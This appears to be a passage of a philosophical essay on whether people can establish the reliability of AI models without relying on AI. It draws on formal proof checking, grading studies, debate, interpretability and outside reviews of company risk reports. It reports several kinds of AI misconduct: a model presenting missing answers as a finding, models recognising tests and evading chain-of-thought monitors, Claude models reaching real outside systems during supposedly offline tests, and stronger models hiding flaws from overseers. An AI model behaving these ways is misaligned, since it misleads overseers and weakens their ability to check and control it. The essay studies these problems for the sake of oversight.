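The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from some easily described exceptions. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page note and a very large amount of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. There was no paper to read, as Maier (2026) explained three days later in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*.

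A person, a program or an AI can write a Lean proof by any method. Lean turns what they write into a fully explicit argument and passes it to a small program called the *kernel*, which contains little more than the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel checks only whether each step follows by those rules from the axioms or from something it has already accepted, and it rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

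Kernels can be short enough for a person to read. A personal blog post, *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, puts the core of one independent Lean checker at just over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports. The length of the proof hardly matters if there is enough computer time. Earlier in November, the pseudonymous mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to a 240-million-line Lean library that confirms the Riemann hypothesis for zeros up to a height of 10⁸. Building it took over 240,000 processor hours, or about 27 years on a single processor. Alpöge's proof covers every zero, and one checker, nanoda, checked it in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

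A proof with a false step has almost no chance of passing a working kernel, so a pass is strong evidence that the proof is correct. It would be equally strong evidence if a known fraud had written the 17 million lines. People can therefore accept the result without taking any premise from Claude or having a view about how reliable it is. Asking a model whether it was right is very different. The user who had a model mark its own 100 chemistry answers would have seen a perfect score whether or not the answers were true.

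Human proofs don't always get such a thorough check. De Moura (2025), who created Lean, quotes the mathematician Peter Scholze on a theorem whose proof obsessed him for much of 2019. Scholze thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and he still had small doubts himself. In November 2020 he challenged others to formalise the proof. By the following May, a team led by Johan Commelin had used Lean to check the part he was least sure of, making only minor corrections.

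### What people still have to read

A proof assistant's kernel can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. If someone defined the zeta function wrongly, so that it was never zero, the statement "all its zeros lie on the critical line" would be true simply because there were no zeros, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. A person has to read the definitions and the theorem statement and decide whether they mean what mathematicians mean.

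The statements people have to check are short. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, identifies two files out of 175,187 that contain the whole claim. The other files only support it, and the kernel would catch a mistake in any of them. People also didn't have to rely on Alpöge for a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on a formal statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, well over a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof.

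The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked everything within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools compared the statement Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's and found them identical, which rules out a lookalike theorem with one symbol changed. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland listed every axiom that the main theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones. The list would have included "the Riemann hypothesis is true" if that had been added as an axiom.

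Lean's website advertises a kernel that "guarantees absolute correctness", which is too strong. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of bugs in the Lean kernel and other checkers during 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. The checkers had worked well for years, but a source can be reliable in the situations where people normally use it and unreliable elsewhere, and AI changes the situation. A human mathematician is very unlikely to make an honest mistake that happens to hit an obscure bug, but an AI system that tries millions of things until the checker accepts one might hit it, even without any intent to deceive. Breitner calls the worry theoretical and has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

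One remedy for bugs in proof checkers is to use many checkers, since a bug in one will probably not be in another. A public collection now has 36. Another remedy is to prove that a checker works. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. People still have to trust the check of that proof and the computers it ran on, but they already trusted this sort of thing before language models existed.

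Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so if the assistant had misreported a result, his table would have been wrong. Because other volunteers did runs too, the whole verification is very unlikely to have failed this way. Anyone with a large enough computer can also run the same programs without an assistant. Most people will instead believe the volunteers, relying on ordinary testimony that traces back to people who found out by running a program.

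Checking the proof in Lean settles whether the hypothesis is true but gives little idea why. In Tymoczko's terms, the proof is fully formal, but nobody has surveyed it. In its statement, the community looks forward to mathematicians explaining the proof's new ideas, as they did for the Jacobian map. If they never manage it, the result will still be checkable, but a mathematician might feel that she has been told the answer without learning why it is true.

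### Grading by hand at Epoch AI

Most answers can't be checked by a program the way Lean's kernel checks a formal proof. Nobody can write "this chart is easy to understand" or "this experiment is worth running" as a Lean theorem in a way that leaves the difficult part to the machine. Someone who knows the job has to look at the result.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested whether AI models could do its own work. In October, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch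 would have rejected or revised every piece of work included in that average.

The mistakes were obvious. For a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a human designer given the same task produced a clean one.

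Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

People can check AI output on these tasks well, though it takes a lot of their time. But a grader's rubric can only list the things she knows to look for. The score wouldn't reflect a kind of mistake that nobody at Epoch would recognise, or anything a model did better than the staff could appreciate. This doesn't matter much while models are failing for reasons that any employee can see, but it would matter more for a model that scored 100%.

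Success can also lead people to check less. Epoch dropped one task, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and the staff now partly automate it. People will presumably look less closely at those charts from now on, and a growing share may go unchecked even though they are as easy to check as before.

### Judging research proposals

Hand grading assumes that competent people roughly agree about what good work is. They often disagree about which proposals for AI safety research are good, and *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether AI models can tell the good ones from the bad. There is no answer key, so the test uses the preferences of experienced researchers. Anthropic, where two of the paper's three authors work, acknowledges on its Alignment Science Blog that this leaves the right answer unclear whenever the researchers disagree.

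In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing them with a partner. Before the discussions, two researchers who had read the same pair of proposals agreed about which was better only 53% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which rose to 68% only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence afterwards.

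The finished test keeps only the 92 pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers matched the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and every other model was too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Someone tossing a coin for 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model's score is only just outside that range. Swapping the order in which a model saw the two proposals could change its stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points.

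Although AI wrote all of the proposals, they weren't too advanced for the researchers, so the disagreement about them doesn't show that people can't check AI output. People disagree about human research proposals too.

The reasons for the disagreements are more informative than the scores. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and classified why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. More time would help with that. A reader of the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the schedule of 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. More reading might not settle that, but doing the research could.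 In 21%, they disagreed about how much importance, novelty and ease should count, or how to combine them, which even finishing the project wouldn't settle.

Waiting for the outcome would also be expensive. The test is modelled on human proposals that each allow for four months' work by one or two researchers and $15,000 a month for computing. On the same budget, carrying out all 50 proposals in the test could cost $3 million for computing alone and take at least 200 months of researchers' time. Someone would then have to judge which results were more valuable.

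### What might be left

When people can't redo an AI's work, they can still check its answer if it is easy to confirm, if a program can check it, or if the outcome arrives in time. Fewer questions meet none of these conditions than people usually assume when they discuss superhuman AI. People can check most of mathematics, as long as they can read the theorems, and they can check predictions about molecules or next week's weather.

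People can't safely check some forecasts by waiting to see whether they come true. If a model wrongly concludes that a new AI system will remain safe after it becomes much more powerful, people may find out only after the harm has happened. Policy advice is also hard to check, because a government that follows an AI's advice sees what happened under that policy but not what would have happened under the alternative. Economists try to estimate this by comparing similar places and periods, which sometimes works.

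Some formal results also have statements that are too long to read. Alpöge's result could be stated in two short files, but a theorem that the software running a national power grid is safe would need a definition of "safe" covering every way the grid could fail, which might run to a million lines. If an AI wrote that definition, a kernel could confirm the proof, but nobody could tell whether the definition was right.

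A more ordinary output that people might be unable to check fully is a judgement that weighs an enormous amount of evidence. A model might read 50,000 medical papers and conclude that a common drug slightly raises the risk of a rare disease. Doctors could check the model's description of any one paper, or read a sample of 200. But the conclusion might depend on how thousands of small, conflicting findings add up, and no committee could redo that work. A large enough trial could still test the conclusion, though for a rare disease it might need millions of patients and take decades.

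People also can't check an AI's answers to questions about what is worth doing, but this has little to do with AI. The researchers in TASTE often disagreed about such questions, people couldn't settle them with each other before AI, and some philosophers doubt that they have correct answers at all. An AI that specialised in them would be in much the same position as the crystal gazer who describes only the afterlife. By contrast, there is a fact about whether the drug causes the disease, and a great deal of evidence bears on it, but people may have no practical way of using all of that evidence except through an AI.

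## Arguments for the reliability of AI that do not rely on AI

Even if no doctor can check the model's conclusion about the drug and the rare disease, doctors might still have good reason to believe it, if they had good reason to think that the model is usually right about questions like this one. People believe thermometers on the same basis, without checking each reading. So a few uncheckable answers are not enough to make AI unvindicable. The full argument would run:

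1. People cannot check some AI answers without relying on AI.
2. Any otherwise good argument that AI is reliable on those questions must take a premise from AI.
3. A source is unvindicable on a set of questions if every otherwise good argument for its reliability on them takes a premise from that source.
4. Therefore, AI is unvindicable on the questions in premise 1.

Premise 3 applies Alston's definition to a limited set of questions, and premise 1 is true of the drug, at least until someone runs a very large trial. Premise 2 is much easier to doubt, because people often show that a method works without testing it on the cases that interest them. In 1949 the chemists James Arnold and Willard Libby tested radiocarbon dating on samples of known age, including wood from Egyptian tombs. Archaeologists then used it on bones and charcoal that they could not date precisely any other way.

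Premise 2 is also ambiguous. A person takes a premise from a model when she believes something because the model said it. But she can also use its words as evidence without believing them, as a detective does with a suspect's statement. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr did this in 2023 with a chess engine that plays far better than any human. They found that it sometimes gave very different scores to two boards that were equivalent under the rules, such as mirror images. At least one score had to be wrong, and someone who would lose every game to the engine can see that. Tests like this use a model's output without trusting it, though they can only find errors, since a model could be consistent and still wrong.

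### Galileo's telescope

In August 1609 Galileo took Venetian senators up a bell tower and showed them ships through his telescope. By his account, the ships were so far out that they had to sail for two hours or more before anyone could see them with the naked eye. A sceptical senator could check what the telescope showed by waiting for the ships to come into view. The following January, Galileo pointed a better telescope at Jupiter and found moons, which nobody could travel to and check.

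In 2001, the philosopher Philip Kitcher defended a way of reasoning he called the Galilean strategy. If an instrument is accurate wherever people can check it, and they have no particular reason to think it works differently where they can't, they may trust it there too.

Some of Galileo's contemporaries thought they had a reason to doubt that the telescope was as reliable for the sky as it was on earth. After he demonstrated it in Bologna in April 1610, a young astronomer called Martin Horky wrote to Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on earth but deceived people in the sky, where single stars looked double. Most educated people believed that the heavens were made of a different substance from anything on earth, so testing the telescope on ships might well have given them little evidence that it showed planets accurately.

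Extrapolation sometimes fails. In the 1960s researchers compared radiocarbon dates with the rings of very old bristlecone pines and found that the dates for the oldest samples were several centuries too recent. Researchers had assumed that the air always contained the same proportion of radioactive carbon, which was roughly true for the last 3,000 years or so but not before that.

A model could fail in the same way. Suppose a user is considering two hypotheses. On hypothesis A, the model is right 99% of the time on every kind of question. On hypothesis B, it is right 99% of the time on questions people can check and 60% of the time on the rest. She gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. Then she checks 1,000 answers and finds that 990 are right.

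Both hypotheses predicted exactly that, so the odds are still 4 to 1. They would still be 4 to 1 after a million more checks. The accuracy she should expect on uncheckable questions is therefore what it was at the start:

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.912

Her checks ruled out many worse hypotheses, such as that the model is right only 70% of the time on everything, but they can't show whether accuracy drops at the point where checking stops.

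The expected accuracy of 91.2% averages two possibilities. If a user asks 1,000 questions whose answers she can't check, the model will probably make about 10 mistakes, but there is a one in five chance that it will make about 400. Asking more questions won't bring the error rate closer to the average of about one in eleven.

### What would tell the two hypotheses apart

The most useful evidence would come from questions that nobody could check when the model answered them but that somebody can check now. Ten of these would be more useful than a million that people could already check. Suppose a model predicted the shapes of ten molecules, and chemists later built an instrument that could measure them. The probability that all ten predictions were right would be about 0.90 (0.99¹⁰) under hypothesis A, on which the model is right 99% of the time, and only about 0.006 (0.6¹⁰) under hypothesis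 B, on which it is right 60% of the time. If all ten were right, the odds in favour of A would rise from 4 to 1 to about 600 to 1. If only seven were right, the odds would be nearly 500 to 1 in favour of B.

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test, called sandwiching, that can be run now. People who can't judge a model's answers themselves work with it to try to get correct ones, and experts then check how well they did. The non-experts stand in for a future humanity in which even experts might be unable to check the answers.

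A sceptic could move to a hypothesis C, on which the model is right 99% of the time on questions that someone will eventually check and 60% of the time on all others. The ten molecules are no evidence against C. The equivalent hypothesis about a telescope would be absurd, because a lens bends light the same way whether or not anyone will later visit Jupiter. But something in a language model could make its accuracy differ in this way.

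Part of the reason is that companies train models on graded answers. This pushes a model towards right answers if the graders can recognise them, and otherwise towards answers that merely look right. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found signs of this in 2024. After a model was trained this way, people with limited time to check its work approved more of its wrong answers, although it had not become better at the tasks. Nobody intended that result, so training could produce something like B or C without anyone, including the model, trying to mislead people.

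This is more worrying for some subjects than for others. A model presumably applies what it has learned about chemistry from molecules that people can measure to molecules they can't, so its accuracy has a good chance of carrying over. It is harder to say what would carry over to predicting whether a tax reform will have good effects in 40 years, because graders have never been able to reward right answers to questions like that.

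### Models that recognise a test

The other reason to take C seriously is that models can often tell when someone is testing them, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests. Evaluation awareness can show in a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI, for example, tracks how often its models reason there about how someone will grade them.

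Models seem to be getting better at detecting when they are being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points out that GPT-6 Astra already had high evaluation awareness, which sometimes did not appear in its chain of thought. He thinks it is safe to assume that later versions will always detect evaluations unless OpenAI changes course.

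Most of these tests concern how a model behaves, for instance whether it will break a rule to finish a task. If it follows the rules because it has recognised the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Recognising a test has a less direct effect on factual accuracy. A chemistry question looks much the same in an exam as in a laboratory, and a model that recognises the exam may still answer just as well in the laboratory. The findings do show that models can pick up the kind of information that C requires.

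If the user thinks these findings are twice as likely if B is true as if A is, her odds for A fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the accuracy she should expect on uncheckable questions falls from 91.2% to 86%. Arguably, she should adjust less than that, or not at all, because a highly capable and honest model would also notice tests.

She can partly get around the problem by asking 1,000 ordinary questions and later picking 50 of the answers at random to verify, since the model can't have treated those 50 differently. But this only works for questions she can check. A model that can recognise a test could presumably also recognise a question that nobody will be able to check, such as what the world's population will be in 2300.

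OpenAI acknowledged the general problem six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it added a clarification that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to consider this absence alongside the failures it did observe, signs of the model detecting that it was being tested, and the limits of its monitoring. A reader who accepts this advice can still learn from the tests but can't treat them as a random sample of the model's work.

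### Using each model to check the next

People might also be able to work up to the hard questions in small steps. They could check a fairly weak model themselves, use it to check a slightly stronger one, and so on up to a model far more capable than they are.

Whether this is circular depends on what we count as a single source. If AI as a whole is one source, every step after the first relies on a premise from that same source. If each model is a separate source, a person can use the first to vindicate the second without circularity, much as she might use a tested thermometer to test a new one. I don't think the choice matters much, because the chain has a more practical weakness: every step in it has to succeed.

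Suppose each model has a 98% chance of being trustworthy, given that the one below it was trustworthy and approved it. If the links are independent and all of them have to hold, the chance that a chain of 20 holds is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. To get 95% at the top, each link would have to hold with a probability of about 99.7%. The links might also get weaker on the way up. If each is one percentage point worse than the one before, starting from 98%, the chance for the whole chain falls to about 8%. (The top model could still be trustworthy if a link broke, but the chain would no longer be the reason to think so.)

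The first link is already a problem. People can check the weakest model's own answers, but they want to use it to judge answers that they can't check. They can't check those judgments either, so trusting them takes the same kind of extrapolation that a user needs to choose A over B. The difficulty mostly goes away if people could check the answers themselves and only lack the time, because they can then audit a sample of the model's judgments. So a chain is a good way to check more answers, but it is less clear that it is a way to check harder ones.

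In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a weak supervisor trains a strong model. They had a small model, standing in for human supervisors, label a set of questions, and then trained GPT-4 on the labels. Many of the labels were wrong, and GPT-4 could have learned to copy the mistakes, but it usually did better than the small model. When the supervisor was at the level of GPT-2 and the training encouraged GPT-4 to stick to its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. On that task, ordinary training on the weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

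Burns and his colleagues called this *weak-to-strong generalisation*. It is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a model can be more accurate than the people who trained it. But they could measure it only because they had the right answers. They also pointed out that GPT-4 had probably seen people doing similar tasks in its training text, whereas a model might have no such examples of a task no human can do. They added that human mistakes might be easier for a very capable model to imitate than a small model's mistakes.

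In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They rated the players with Elo, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher should take about ten of every eleven available game points. From the results, they estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed in controlling a system rated 400 points above the overseer at the bottom. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for a debating game, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10% for finding a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in code, and 9.4% for a war game. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

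These figures are far below 98% per link, though they come from a harsher test, because the stronger model in the games was trying to win. A chain might do much better with a model that wasn't trying to fool anyone, but people want the chain partly because they don't know whether they have such a model.

### Debate

The debating game comes from a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a person decides who has won. The game is designed so that she doesn't have to check the whole argument. If one model claims that a drug causes a disease, the other can challenge the weakest step, perhaps by arguing that the first misread a study. The first has to defend that step, and the dispute narrows until it concerns something small enough for a person to look up. In an idealised version, a judge who can only check short arguments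 could settle questions whose full arguments are enormously long.

If this worked, it would be a counterexample to premise 2. The judge would use the models' arguments to find a passage in a paper, read it, and draw her own conclusion without believing either model. She would have to assume that the opposing model would have attacked a different step if that step had been wrong and the passage had been sound. This is an assumption about how well the models debate, and people could test it on questions with known answers.

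Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024. Judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read, while two debaters had the text and could quote from it, with a tool to check that the quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without debate. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate helped weak judges when the debaters had a text the judges lacked. On tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters' only advantage was better reasoning, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judges answer alone.

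That limits what the story experiment can tell us about very advanced AI. A debater can show the decisive paragraph to judges who lack the text, but there may be no such paragraph when the debaters' advantage is better reasoning. Beth Barnes and Christiano described the worst case in 2020. A dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains a mistake, but neither debater knows where it is, so the honest one can't point to it. The conclusion about the drug might be like this, since it depends on thousands of small findings, any of which could be slightly off without settling whether the conclusion is right.

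### Looking inside the model

In 1611 Kepler published an account of how lenses form images, which answered Horky's objection better than more tests on ships would have. If a telescope works by bending light, and light from Jupiter bends like light from a ship, there is no reason for the telescope to fail in the sky. A comparable account of a language model might show that it uses the same process on checkable and uncheckable questions. If the user thought this evidence was five times as likely under A as under B, her odds on A would rise from 4 to 1 to 20 to 1, and her expected accuracy from 91.2% to about 97%.

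Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how AI systems produce their outputs. It has fully succeeded with some very small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. They found that it turned the numbers into angles and combined them using trigonometry, and confirmed this by removing parts of the network and seeing what stopped working. Anyone who knows the relevant mathematics can follow the explanation, which doesn't rely on an AI's judgement. An explanation like this would let people predict how the network will do on a sum they have never tried.

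Researchers increasingly use AI to study large models. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. They tested each explanation by using it to predict when the neuron would be active and comparing the predictions with its recorded activity. A good match is evidence for an explanation whoever wrote it, so using AI in this way need not be circular. Most of the explanations matched poorly, and only a little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

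Using AI to check AI is harder to avoid when nobody has a recording to compare. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to read another model's internal numbers and answer questions about them in ordinary words. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues, who built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it came from, although it could detect the other one. The same happened with 20 models that each had a secret word. The researchers could see the blind spot because they had put the fixations there, whereas with an ordinary model they would have had only the oracle's report that nothing was wrong.

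Reading a model's chain of thought needs no special tool, but a model can have reasons for an answer that it doesn't write down. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most, though he grants that monitoring both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage.

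Companies also keep records of what a model did during training and testing, but these are useful only if someone reads them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. It had found the incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering material for outside evaluators.

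Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them all.

The evidence about what Claude had done came largely from Claude. One check on its reliability is that it found all four incidents that were already known. A reviewer that missed half of all such incidents would find all four only one time in 16, so the result is evidence that Claude was not a very careless reviewer. But this is a small test, all four incidents came from tests built by the same company, and a different kind of incident might have been harder to spot.

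People could also read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude had cleared. If they read 3,000 and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that Claude had wrongly cleared fewer than one in 1,000. But out of 9.2 million transcripts, there could be up to about 9,000 mistakes. Sampling is therefore a good way to show without AI that a model is usually right, but not to rule out a rare disaster.

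### An outside review of Anthropic's argument

Companies already write long arguments that their models are safe, and outsiders have begun to review these arguments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

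*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. An aligned model can still be unreliable, since it can be wrong about chemistry, for example. But a model that misled people on purpose would be least reliable on the questions they couldn't check, so an argument that a model isn't misaligned is also an argument against the worst version of B.

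Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment which nobody has noticed, and which affects a model's behaviour in general, is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four grounds for this:

- its experience with earlier models
- experiments in which it designed training to produce bad behaviour
- the particular training that these models received
- its tests of the models themselves

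The first and last are extrapolations, and the other two concern the mechanism. None has to start from a model's word, though Anthropic used AI for much of the work. It names evaluation awareness among the limitations. (The report also has a section containing Claude's review of the risk assessment. A reader can use any objection she finds there and check it for herself, but an endorsement would be worth much less.)

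Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic concluded, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

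This is a kind of vindication, because people outside the company examined evidence and reached a favourable conclusion without having to rely on a model's testimony. But their main premise was that the models couldn't do enough damage, and that will stop being true. The comparison with perception concerns AI whose answers people can't check, and nobody could defend such a system on the ground that it wasn't very capable. METR would then need to rely more on the grounds it found inadequate.

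METR does not always accept the claims it reviews. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had much more access to private evidence for the November review than for the earlier one.

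More access didn't remove the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic removed from the published version most of what METR had found most informative. METR's staff may therefore have a better argument than their readers. A reader can accept their conclusion on testimony, as most people accept the results of a drug trial, without being able to examine the evidence herself.

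### How far people can vindicate AI

Premise 2 is false as it stands. People can argue from the accuracy of a model's checked answers to that of its unchecked ones, test it on questions that become checkable later, and study how it works. None of this requires believing something because an AI said it. These arguments vary in how much they support.

People can check a proof in Lean without an argument that the model is reliable. They can also compare a model's predictions about molecules or the weather with later outcomes, including on questions that nobody could check when the model answered them. This can give them strong evidence that the model's accuracy carries over to questions they can't yet check. I think AI's reliability has been vindicated in these areas, or at least can be with ordinary scientific work, done separately for each model version.

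Predictions about a new drug's rare side effects are harder to check. People can test the model on older drugs whose rare side effects later became clear, provided those results weren't in its training data. If it does well, that is decent evidence that its predictions about the new drug are reliable. But the test only covers side effects that somebody eventually noticed, and the ones nobody noticed may be harder to predict.

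These arguments give even less support to an AI's forecast that a much more powerful AI system will stay safe. There are few past cases to test the model on, its training could not have rewarded correct answers, and it might have a stake in the result. A model that has been honest and accurate about everything else is still more likely to be right than one that hasn't, but that record may not change anyone's initial estimate much.

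Whether AI is unvindicable on such questions depends on what counts as an "otherwise good" argument in Alston's definition. If a good argument only has to raise the probability that the source is reliable, AI is vindicable on almost every question, though often weakly. If it has to give people enough reason to risk something important on the answer, AI may be unvindicable on some of the questions that matter most. An expected accuracy of 91.2% is enough for a doctor deciding whether to order another study, but not for a government deciding whether to let AI run its power grid.

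Even on the stricter standard, AI would differ from perception, because we have almost nothing with which to begin arguing that perception is reliable without relying on perception itself. An argument for the reliability of AI could still draw on our senses, memory, laboratories, arithmetic and other people, although these may support only part of the case.

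## Default entitlement to trust computers and AI

Even if the evidence that an AI system is reliable is too weak, people might not need such evidence to trust it. They have little independent evidence that their eyesight is reliable, yet most philosophers think they may trust their eyes anyway. If people have a default entitlement to trust their senses, perhaps they also have one to believe what an AI tells them.

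A default entitlement to trust an AI model can't come from the lack of independent reasons to trust it. If it did, a company could improve its model's standing by deleting the test results and preventing anyone from running the tests again.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* surveys four philosophers' accounts of what gives people a right to hold a belief. One of them, Fred Dretske, argued in 2000 that people have a right to some perceptual beliefs because they can't help having them. Someone who looks at a tree in daylight, for example, can't decide not to believe it is there. People can usually hold back from believing a chatbot, so this reason usually doesn't apply to what chatbots tell them.

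Graham and Pedersen (2020), in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, associate the idea mainly with Crispin Wright and Tyler Burge. Wright argued in 2004 that people may take for granted what a worthwhile inquiry presupposes, if they have no good reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions that are no more secure. On this account, the fact that perception can't be vindicated matters only because worthwhile inquiries depend on perception. A woman studying birds has to presuppose that her eyes work, but not that a chatbot works, at least while she can study birds without one.

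Burge's account looks more promising for AI, because he applied it to what people tell each other and later to computers.

### Reid's children and the stranger from Spokane

In 1764 Thomas Reid wrote that people are born with a tendency to tell the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and a matching tendency to believe what others say, which he called the principle of credulity. He thought even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. He also argued that people don't learn credulity by discovering that others are honest. If they did, it would be weakest in small children and grow with experience, but small children believe almost anything.

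Reid's account explains why people trust each other, but it doesn't show that they have a right to. It does suggest why their trust usually turns out well, since most speakers tell the truth. People bring the same credulity to chatbots, but Reid's account gives no reason to expect chatbots to have a matching tendency to tell the truth.

Burge defended a view similar to Reid's in a 1993 paper, *Content Preservation*. According to his *acceptance principle*, a person who understands a claim that a source presents as true is entitled to accept it, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, gives the example of a stranger who mentions that she grew up in Spokane. David Hume would have wanted evidence that the stranger is honest and well informed, but Burge thinks the listener can believe her without it.

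A person can have an entitlement in Burge's sense without being able to defend it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains, a small child can be entitled to believe what she sees without understanding why, or even having the concepts to ask. But for Burge, the ability that produced the belief must be working properly and must reliably produce true beliefs in normal conditions, though nobody has to show first that it is reliable.

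His argument for the acceptance principle runs roughly as follows:

1. An intelligible message is a sign of a rational source.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth.
3. Therefore, an intelligible message is a sign of truth.

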